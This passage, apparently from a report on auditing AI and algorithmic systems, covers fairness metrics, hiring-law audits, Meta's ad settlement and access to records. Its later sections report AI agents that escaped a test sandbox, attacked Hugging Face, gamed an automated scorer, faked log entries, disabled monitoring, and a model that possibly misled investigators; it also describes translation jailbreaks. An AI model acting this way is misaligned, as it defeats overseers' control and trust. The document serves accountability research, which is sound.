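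The impact ratio also works badly for rare failures. Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 99.9 percent of English speakers in distress and to 99 percent of Zulu speakers. The impact ratio for safe responses is 0.99, yet Zulu speakers get an unsafe response ten times as often. Any model that responds safely at least 80 percent of the time to every group passes the four-fifths rule. An auditor of safeguards should compare failure rates rather than success rates, and publish both the failure rates and their ratio.

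### Changing only the group

Applicants from different groups may also differ in experience or qualifications, so unequal selection rates don't show that a tool reacted to the group itself. In a paired test, the tester removes these other differences by submitting two inputs that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name.

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known example in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, and randomly gave each a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of the others, an impact ratio of 0.67. Because the names were assigned at random, qualifications cannot explain the gap. But a name can also suggest social class, so critics dispute how much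 of the gap was a reaction to race alone.

Language models are much easier to test this way than employers, because a tester can submit thousands of pairs in an afternoon. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington varied the names on more than 500 résumés and gave them to three models that rank documents by how well they match a job description. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85 percent of the tests and women's names in 11 percent.

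To analyse such a test, the auditor counts the pairs in which the two responses differ. Suppose she sends a chatbot 1,000 pairs of requests, and it treats both versions alike in 940, refuses only the version with the first name in 40, and refuses only the version with the second name in 20. If names made no difference, the 60 mismatched pairs would split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. A chatbot may respond differently to the same prompt on two occasions, which also creates mismatches, but these should split about evenly between the two names.

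Paired testing suits frontier models because it requires only black-box access, meaning permission to send inputs and read outputs. It also needs no answer key, because the auditor compares the two responses with each other. But this comparison can miss cases where both responses are equally bad, and the auditor cannot tell from invented pairs how often unequal treatment occurs in real use.

### COMPAS and the choice of metric

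A third approach compares error rates between groups. An American dispute over a criminal risk score showed how much the result depends on which error rate the auditor chooses. The score, COMPAS, is sold by Northpointe and rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

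| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Larson and colleagues concluded that the errors disadvantaged Black defendants. Northpointe replied that they had used the wrong measure. A judge sees only the score, and a medium or high score meant about the same for both groups, since roughly 60 percent of the people who received one in each group reoffended.

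*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the journalists assembled their two-year data. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. This changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the table's last row is less reliable than the two above it.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why with an identity that links the three measures to the base rate, which is the share of a group that actually reoffends:

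**false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)**

The identity follows from counting. Multiplying the base rate by (1 − false negative rate) gives the share of the group that the score correctly flags. Multiplying that by (1 − precision) / precision gives the share it wrongly flags, and dividing by the share who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Take two invented groups of 1,000 people:

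| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 150 / 500 = 30% | 60 / 800 = 7.5% |

If the score for group A were improved until its false positive rate also fell to 7.5 percent, while still catching 350 reoffenders, precision would be about 90 percent in group A and 70 percent in group B. A flag would then no longer indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. This difference can be avoided only if the groups have equal base rates or the score never wrongly flags anyone.

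The right measure depends on who is asking. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the false positive rate, and a judge deciding how seriously to take a score cares about precision. Neither measure detects faults in the records. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, policing accounts for some of the difference in base rates.

An auditor therefore has to choose the metric before seeing the results. Suppose a developer promises that the system it uses to suspend malicious accounts "treats users equally in every language". If the share of malicious accounts differs between languages, the system will almost certainly look unequal on some metrics and may look equal on another. A developer that can choose the metric after seeing the results will choose one that makes the system look equal.

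### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 sets a metric for auditing automated hiring and promotion tools for bias. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use such a tool to have it audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates it is being used. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first anywhere to mandate an independent bias audit of algorithmic systems.

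The auditor calculates impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. She uses selection rates if the tool selects candidates, or the share of each group scoring above the overall median if it scores them. If 60 percent of white men score above the median, the highest share of any group, and 36 percent of Black women do, the impact ratio for Black women is 36/60, or 0.6.

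An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied, because the law sets no pass mark. Nor does it require auditors to check whether the tool picks good employees, so a tool that chose at random would get excellent results. The city's rules also leave a lot open. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they defer to the auditor on how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and they let an employer leave out some historical data as long as it says so. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability and demographic inclusiveness among the problems they met when they automated these audits. (Their company sells auditing software, so they know the audits well but also have something to sell.)

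The larger problem is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city interprets this to mean that the tool's output is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside the résumé can conclude that it is exempt and does not have to tell anyone.

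Lucas Wright, J. Nathan Matias and colleagues measured the effect in *Null Compliance* (2024). Their 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs do not count. Nobody outside these companies can tell which, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty.

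The city's enforcement did little to resolve it. New York's State Comptroller audited the responsible department and in December 2025 judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem among 32 companies, where the Comptroller's team found 17 potential violations. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a Comptroller newsletter reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the city's own reviews of bias audits were inadequate, and that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

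Safety frameworks have a similar weakness, because many of a developer's strictest promises apply only once a model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold, and the developer usually decides whether it has. An auditor who accepts that decision without testing it may have nothing left to check.

### Meta's housing advertisements

The closest precedent for verifying a developer's promise about a running system comes from advertising. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's algorithms for choosing who sees housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled the same month. It paid the maximum legal penalty, $115,054, and promised to build a "Variance Reduction System" that would make the people who see a housing ad more like the people eligible to see it.

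The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) did not say how large the improvement had to be. The two sides had until December to agree on metrics. If they failed, the settlement would lapse and both would return to their earlier legal positions, so Meta had a strong reason to accept a numerical target.

Variance is the share of an ad's impressions, or individual displays, that would have to move between groups to match a baseline. The baseline is the ad's eligible audience, which consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, each weighted by how many ads they saw in that time. If the baseline is half women but women receive 60 percent of the ad's impressions, the variance is 10 percent. Most users don't tell Meta their race, so the company estimates it from surnames and postal areas.

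In a letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) set out the share of housing ads that had to stay within each variance limit, and by when. The table shows these targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The last column shows the results that Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reported for May to August 2024.

| Variance limit | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | By December 2023 | Reported for mid-2024 |
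|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta nominated and paid the reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, but the Justice Department had to consent. The reviewer was not allowed to have worked for either side on the case. Every four months, it had to confirm that Meta had met the targets or explain in detail why the reviewer couldn't confirm this. If Meta withheld information, the dispute could go to the judge. The agreement ran to June 2026.

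Guidehouse confirmed Meta's compliance. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, which is unsurprising because it calculated them from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. It also created a synthetic dataset covering ten days of ads and used it to test Meta's sampling, race estimates and arithmetic. This test could reveal errors in Meta's calculations, but not whether the totals Meta supplied were accurate.

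The invented data also showed how much a technical choice can affect the results. Meta assigned a user to a racial group if the estimated probability was above 50 percent. When Guidehouse raised that threshold to 60 percent, the share of ads with at least 300 impressions that met the stricter race limit fell by 1.9 percentage points, though Meta's privacy measures may account for some of the change. According to an earlier Guidehouse report, Meta had exceeded the corresponding target by only 2.0 points in late 2023. Guidehouse considered 50 percent reasonable, and Meta said it had chosen it while working with the Justice Department. Without such an agreement, a company could pick whichever threshold let it meet its target.

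*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out two gaps in the agreed metric. It counts impressions, not people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would score as perfectly balanced by sex. It also counts every ad equally, so Meta could exceed the 10 percent limit for race on the largest 19 percent of ads and still comply. In a sample of political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all impressions. The paper shows that the settlement leaves these gaps open, not that Meta has exploited them.

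Imana and colleagues also tested the system without Meta's data. They ran the same ads twice to demographically balanced audiences, once labelled as housing ads, which switches the system on, and once without the label. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10 percent with the system off and below 10 percent with it on. They could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the ads that ran with the system on, which meant the variance for those ads was bound to be low. The change in who saw the ads is therefore better evidence than the variance figures.

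Alongside the improvement, ads with the system on reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average across all 36 pairs, and each person reached cost the advertiser 12 percent more. In four of six tests of one ad, both groups being compared saw the ad less. The settlement allowed this because it required similar treatment but did not require that anyone be better off.

Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, but it published no targets for them, so no one could accuse it of missing one. Imana and colleagues ran an ad for a hair product under each label, with three audiences. With the system off, 60 to 65 percent of impressions went to Black users. The housing label lowered this to 43 or 44 percent, but the employment and credit labels lowered it only to 55 to 60 percent. The test was small and used a single ad, but it suggests that the system did much less where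 Meta had not agreed to any targets.

A developer could structure a safety commitment the same way, promising, for example, that by a given date no more than 2 percent of its chatbot's answers about self-harm will be unacceptable in languages that together cover 95 percent of users. Weighting by users avoids counting small and large ads equally, and a limit on failures prevents the company from achieving equality by making the product worse for everyone. An outside auditor could then check the reported figures by running their own tests, as Imana and colleagues did.

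Two features of the Meta case carry over less easily to AI safety commitments. A computer can count ad impressions, but somebody has to judge whether an answer about self-harm is acceptable. Meta also agreed to targets because it was facing a lawsuit under the Fair Housing Act, and most safety commitments aren't backed by a comparable law.

The reviewer's dependence on Meta's totals is easier to fix. In August 2026, Meta settled a separate case with US states over harm to children. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will have broad access to company information and will be able to communicate directly with the states' attorneys general. Meta and a committee of the states will choose the auditor together, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms* (2026).

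### Safeguards across users and languages

Researchers have used paired tests to see whether chatbots treat users differently. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared ChatGPT's responses to the same requests from users with different names. Another language model rated the differences as harmful stereotypes in around 0.1 percent of cases overall, and in up to about 1 percent for some tasks with older models. Its ratings matched people's more than 90 percent of the time for gender but less often for race, so the racial results are weaker evidence. The study is also limited because OpenAI was testing its own product.

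Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT put a short biography of the user before each question in a standard test. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, refused 3.6 percent of questions without a biography and nearly 11 percent when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker. Both this model and the ones OpenAI tested are now old, so the figures provide little evidence about current products, but an auditor could rerun either test on a new model. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) extends the approach to English dialects. In its audit of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, questions in minority dialects got worse answers.

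The largest gaps have been between languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with less than 1 percent of the requests in English, but for 79 percent of them it complied with at least one translation. The rate for any single language was lower, but an attacker can try several languages.

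Government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tested two openly available models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the model that graded the responses varied between languages. Differences in grading can look like differences in safeguards. Suppose a model fails 4 percent of the time in both English and Telugu, and the grader catches 90 percent of the failures in English but only half of them in Telugu. Ignoring false alarms, the measured failure rates would be 3.6 percent in English and 2 percent in Telugu, even though the true rates are the same. An auditor comparing languages therefore needs human-labelled answers in each one to check the grader's accuracy.

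Whether a safeguard should work equally well for all groups depends on its purpose. A safeguard for people in distress should protect Zulu speakers as well as English speakers, so the gap between them matters. An attacker seeking help with weapons can translate the request into the language where the safeguard is weakest and translate the answer back, so the auditor needs to know the failure rate in that language. A company could close the gap between languages by weakening the English safeguard, but that would only help attackers.

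Many safety commitments involve no comparison between groups. Whether a model is below a biological-weapons threshold does not depend on who is using it. The same is true of whether thieves can copy the model's weights, whether the company ran a promised test before release, and whether it hired an auditor by the agreed date. The White House accord's clause on hacking also requires no comparison, because an intrusion breaks it whoever the victim is.

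## Getting hold of the records

An auditor needs a developer's records to establish whether it ran a promised evaluation before releasing a model, or what staff did when a monitor raised an alarm. Outside tests of the model can't establish either. Auditors of automated decision systems likewise can't learn from outside tests what outcome developers trained a system to predict, or what happened to people after its decisions.

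### Public-records requests

When a government uses a decision system, freedom-of-information law often lets anyone request the records. ProPublica got its COMPAS data this way, by asking the sheriff's office in Broward County, which used the scores, instead of the company that sold them. It received the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. The journalists then matched these to the county's criminal records by name and date of birth to find out who had reoffended. They never got the formula, so they could measure the errors but not trace them to a part of the calculation.

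Journalists got much further in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients a year by how likely they were to be breaking the rules, and investigated many of those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, requested the model under public-records law and published its findings with WIRED in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The city first released the code without the model file, which holds what the model learned from past cases, arguing that people could use the file to game the system, but eventually released it too. The journalists also got a list of the model's 315 inputs, which included caseworkers' impressions of a person's appearance. The city seems to have released the training data, which covered 12,707 past investigations, by accident in the files behind some charts.

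With the model on their own computers, the journalists could take one person's profile, change a single input and record the new score. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch each raised the score. This paired test was more sensitive than one an outsider could run on a system that only returns "investigate" or "don't investigate", because the journalists could see small changes in the score. The method can produce unrealistic profiles, such as a parent whose household has only one member, so the size of any single effect should be treated with some caution. The training data was a deeper problem, because the city had not picked all of those 12,707 people at random, so the model learned partly from earlier decisions about whom to suspect.

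Public-records laws rarely apply to private companies. An auditor can instead request documents that an AI developer has sent to a government, but California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from such requests.

### The health score that predicted cost

Researchers can also make an agreement with whoever holds the data, often the system's customer. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan did so for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). A large academic hospital used a commercial risk score to choose patients with complex needs for a program of extra help. The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, the insurance data used to calculate them, and the patients' later medical records and costs.

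They first compared the health of patients with the same score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

The researchers then looked for the cause. The vendor had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year, and it did this well, since Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care, so an accurate forecast of cost underestimated their need.

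To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models on the same inputs with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The vendor repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients, found the same bias, and worked with the researchers on a combined target that reduced it by 84 percent.

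Each type of record was necessary. With only the scores, the researchers would have seen that fewer Black patients qualified, but could not have ruled out that Black patients were healthier. With scores and health records but no training target, they could only have guessed at the cause. A paired test, which changes only the patient's race, would have found no difference because race was not an input. An auditor of a chatbot's suicide safeguard would similarly want the conversation, the safeguard's decision, and a record of what happened to the user, which developers usually don't have.

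An agreement also lets the supplier control what it supplies. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to academics studying its effect on politics left out about half of its American users, those whose political leaning was unclear. It apologised and called the omission a mistake. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the data did not match figures Facebook had published elsewhere. Without those figures to compare against, researchers would probably have kept using the data.

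### Rights of access, subpoenas and court disclosure

European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and, for some automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court strengthened this right in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her data the check had used and how. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two interests. A ChatGPT user in Europe could use the same law to get their own conversations, but these would cover only one person. Researchers can pool volunteers' files, although volunteers may differ from other users.

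A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. In the United States, state attorneys general can issue one during an investigation, before they sue anyone. Once a lawsuit begins, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can punish a party that refuses or destroys evidence.

A lawsuit over Idaho's Medicaid program, which pays for care for people on low incomes, shows how much access to records can uncover. Around 2011 the state cut the support budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities, using a formula it refused to reveal, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued and obtained the formula and the data behind it. The state had discarded about two thirds of the records it collected to build the formula, because so many contained errors or gaps. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state's method violated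 the participants' right to due process.

A court has also ordered a frontier developer to hand over conversation logs. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to give their lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99 percent of them had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations are a random sample from about two years of traffic, so an outsider could use them to measure how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but the publishers' lawyers may use them only for the copyright case.

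### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has also made research access a legal right. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Qualifying researchers may collect data that is already public on the service, such as posts and view counts. Vetted researchers may also request non-public data in order to study systemic risks or whether the company's measures against them work. (Article 37 separately requires yearly audits.)

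The process for non-public data opened on 29 October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they need the data they request and can protect it. The regulator decides, and the company then has 15 days to ask for changes. The company can argue that it does not have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative. The Commission's rules list examples of what researchers may request, including the results of tests a company ran on new features before launch.

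Even access to public data has been hard to enforce. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing access to public data. The largest platforms had been required to give researchers this access since August 2023, so the first penalty came more than two years later.

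Article 40 applies to an AI developer only if the Commission designates one of its services. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. Even with a designation, researchers would struggle to use Article 40 for a model that a company runs only internally, because the article concerns the risks of the designated service.

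### What a frontier developer has on file

Six types of record bear on most safety commitments.

| Record | What an auditor could establish | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | How often a model or safeguard failed in real use | The company may have deleted them, or never stored them |
| Test runs, including discarded ones | Whether a promised test took place, and whether the published result was typical | Staff may not have kept abandoned runs |
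| Training-run logs | Which data and graders shaped the model, and when a worrying behaviour first appeared | The volume is huge, and companies guard this material most closely |
| Monitoring alerts | What the company's systems noticed, when, and how staff responded | Unmonitored activity produces no alerts |
| Incident reports | That a failure happened, and how the company explained it at the time | The company decides what counts as an incident |
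| Release decisions | Who approved a release, and which results they had at the time | Minutes may record the approval without the reasons |

Discarded test runs matter because a company can mislead with results that are individually accurate. Suppose a model fails 4 percent of the time, and its developer runs the same 500-prompt test ten times and publishes the lowest failure rate. That rate would typically be about 2.7 percent by chance alone, and nobody could detect the selection from the published run. Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering trials before they start, and a developer could do the same with its tests. If it doesn't, an auditor could compare the list of runs with the company's computing bills, since every run costs money.

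Privacy mainly limits access to conversation logs. Removing names helps, but people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in enough detail that a reader could still identify some of them. An auditor can avoid taking copies by working on the company's premises, but then has to depend on the company's computers and staff.

Trade secrecy is a fair reason not to publish training details, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor bound by confidentiality. Companies can also claim it to hide material that is merely embarrassing. Legal privilege can also shield records. After the July incident described below, OpenAI brought in some outside experts to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that in the United States can keep the experts' work out of court.

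Developers can destroy evidence unintentionally by following their retention rules. A commitment that covers a whole year is hard to audit if the logs are kept for only a month. OpenAI normally deletes a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, and its contracts with some business customers require it to store nothing. In the copyright case, a court made the company keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, but that duty ended in September 2025.

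Incomplete logging is the hardest gap to notice, because an empty alert log could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was monitoring. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). An auditor would need to know which activity those systems covered and how often they missed problems. In late July, METR also urged companies to log incidents of AI misbehaviour systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

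### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

An investigation of that kind began within days. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. In July 2026, AI agents running on these models escaped the environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

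OpenAI's technical report describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their findings on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that OpenAI's server name had come up in its own investigation. Logs held by a victim such as Hugging Face are valuable to an auditor because the developer does not control them.

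OpenAI then let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days at OpenAI's offices and two main sources. The first was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. It contained about 1.2 million entries, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning and often millions of words or word fragments long.

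On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample was useful for learning how the attack worked but would exaggerate how many agents took part. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had contact with the board, whether or not they attacked anyone. The original agreement had covered only two days on site, and METR significantly expanded and revised its report after the later visits.

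From this material, METR estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions to their test, but METR concluded that most of them were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

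The records had several gaps:

- **Earlier messages.** OpenAI told the investigators that it had erased an older message board on 6 July, when it replaced the compromised service. They saw one transcript from before that date. But OpenAI's own report says that the company preserved the old service's storage, and it dates the first message to the minute, on 12 May. Some record of the earlier period therefore seems to have survived.
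- **Faked entries.** In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, agents had altered what the record showed a command returning. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
- **Possible deletions.** OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By the day before, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the messages in any important way.
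- **Missing activity.** The investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the board. A sample of that size leaves an uncertainty of about six percentage points either way.

The random check is a good model for other audits because it gives a figure for how complete the records are, so auditors don't have to rely on the company's word. It works only where auditors have two sets of records to compare, and it cannot detect an event missing from both.

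Three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, and in one case it gave a misleadingly innocent account of an agent that had used stolen credentials. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. The model's search for faked entries also missed some that the researchers knew about, so the count of 96 is a minimum.

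OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI withheld nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

The biggest limit was the scope. Redwood researcher Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists three questions the agreement excluded: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. An auditor of OpenAI's safety commitments would ask these questions first.

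OpenAI has published the only detailed account that addresses these questions. It reports that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were probing the internal network, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken over the service hosting the message board. OpenAI shut that service down, fixed what it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed within the week.

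If this timeline is accurate, OpenAI's systems raised alarms, and much of the failure was in how people responded. It also confirms a gap in monitoring, because OpenAI uses AI to read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but had focused this on internal coding work rather than research tests like these. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An auditor with the transcripts could check this by running the monitor on them, but OpenAI designed the monitor knowing what had happened, so a good result would be weak evidence that it would catch the next incident.

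Mandatory reporting might not have produced a fuller account. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work, which OpenAI never intended to release.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI that month for the missing records. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco, alleging unfair and deceptive business practices and a public nuisance.

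The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted news report *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), one of these policies was the Preparedness Framework, which the state says called for continuous and robust monitoring. If so, the case could be an early test of whether a court will hold a frontier developer to its own safety framework.

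The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the complaint, OpenAI did tell the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, the company has not answered detailed questions about such attacks. Without those answers, the figure is hard to interpret, because it could include anything from an agent opening a blocked web page to another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company knows how many tests it ran, either.

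OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

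The reply is partly persuasive, because OpenAI gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, far more than most companies have shown outsiders after a failure. But the independent report cannot resolve the state's main charge, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that it would not cover OpenAI's safeguards. The company's own report supports the claim that staff missed or underrated early warnings. It doesn't establish that OpenAI's public statements were deceptive, which depends on what the company had promised and what it knew when it made each promise.

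Bonta's office had to make its allegations "based on information and belief", the usual legal phrase for facts that a party believes but cannot yet prove. Proving them would take specific records:

- For the alleged breach of policy, the state would need the versions of OpenAI's policies in force in June and July, and settings or logs that show which tests the company was monitoring.
- For the 80 losses of control, it would need the incident list, the definition OpenAI used and the total number of tests.
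- For the claim of deception, it would need dated internal messages and alerts to set beside the company's public statements.

Even a complete alert log might not settle the first of these. The Associated Press reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

The lawsuit gives California stronger tools than the subpoena did, because the state can now question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask a judge to order disclosure. The public may still see little of what the state obtains, because courts often let companies keep commercially sensitive documents confidential and most civil cases settle before trial.

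## What different levels of access to a model allow an auditor to show

An auditor can use records to establish what a company did, but has to examine the model itself to find out what it does or could do. Developers can give auditors anything from an ordinary customer account to full access to the weights, training data and staff.

### Seven steps of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides access into four types. Black-box access, the most limited, is enough for paired tests. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and the numbers it computes while processing an input, and lets the auditor retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model.

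The table splits these types into smaller steps. Each row assumes that the auditor also has the access in the rows above it.

| Step | What the auditor can newly do | Claims it helps her check | What she still takes on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Try what any customer can try, without announcing herself | Can refute a claim that a safeguard holds | Which model version answered, and what real users ask |
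| Programming interface | Run and repeat thousands of tests on a named version | How often the model fails on a stated set of inputs | That the public gets the same version |
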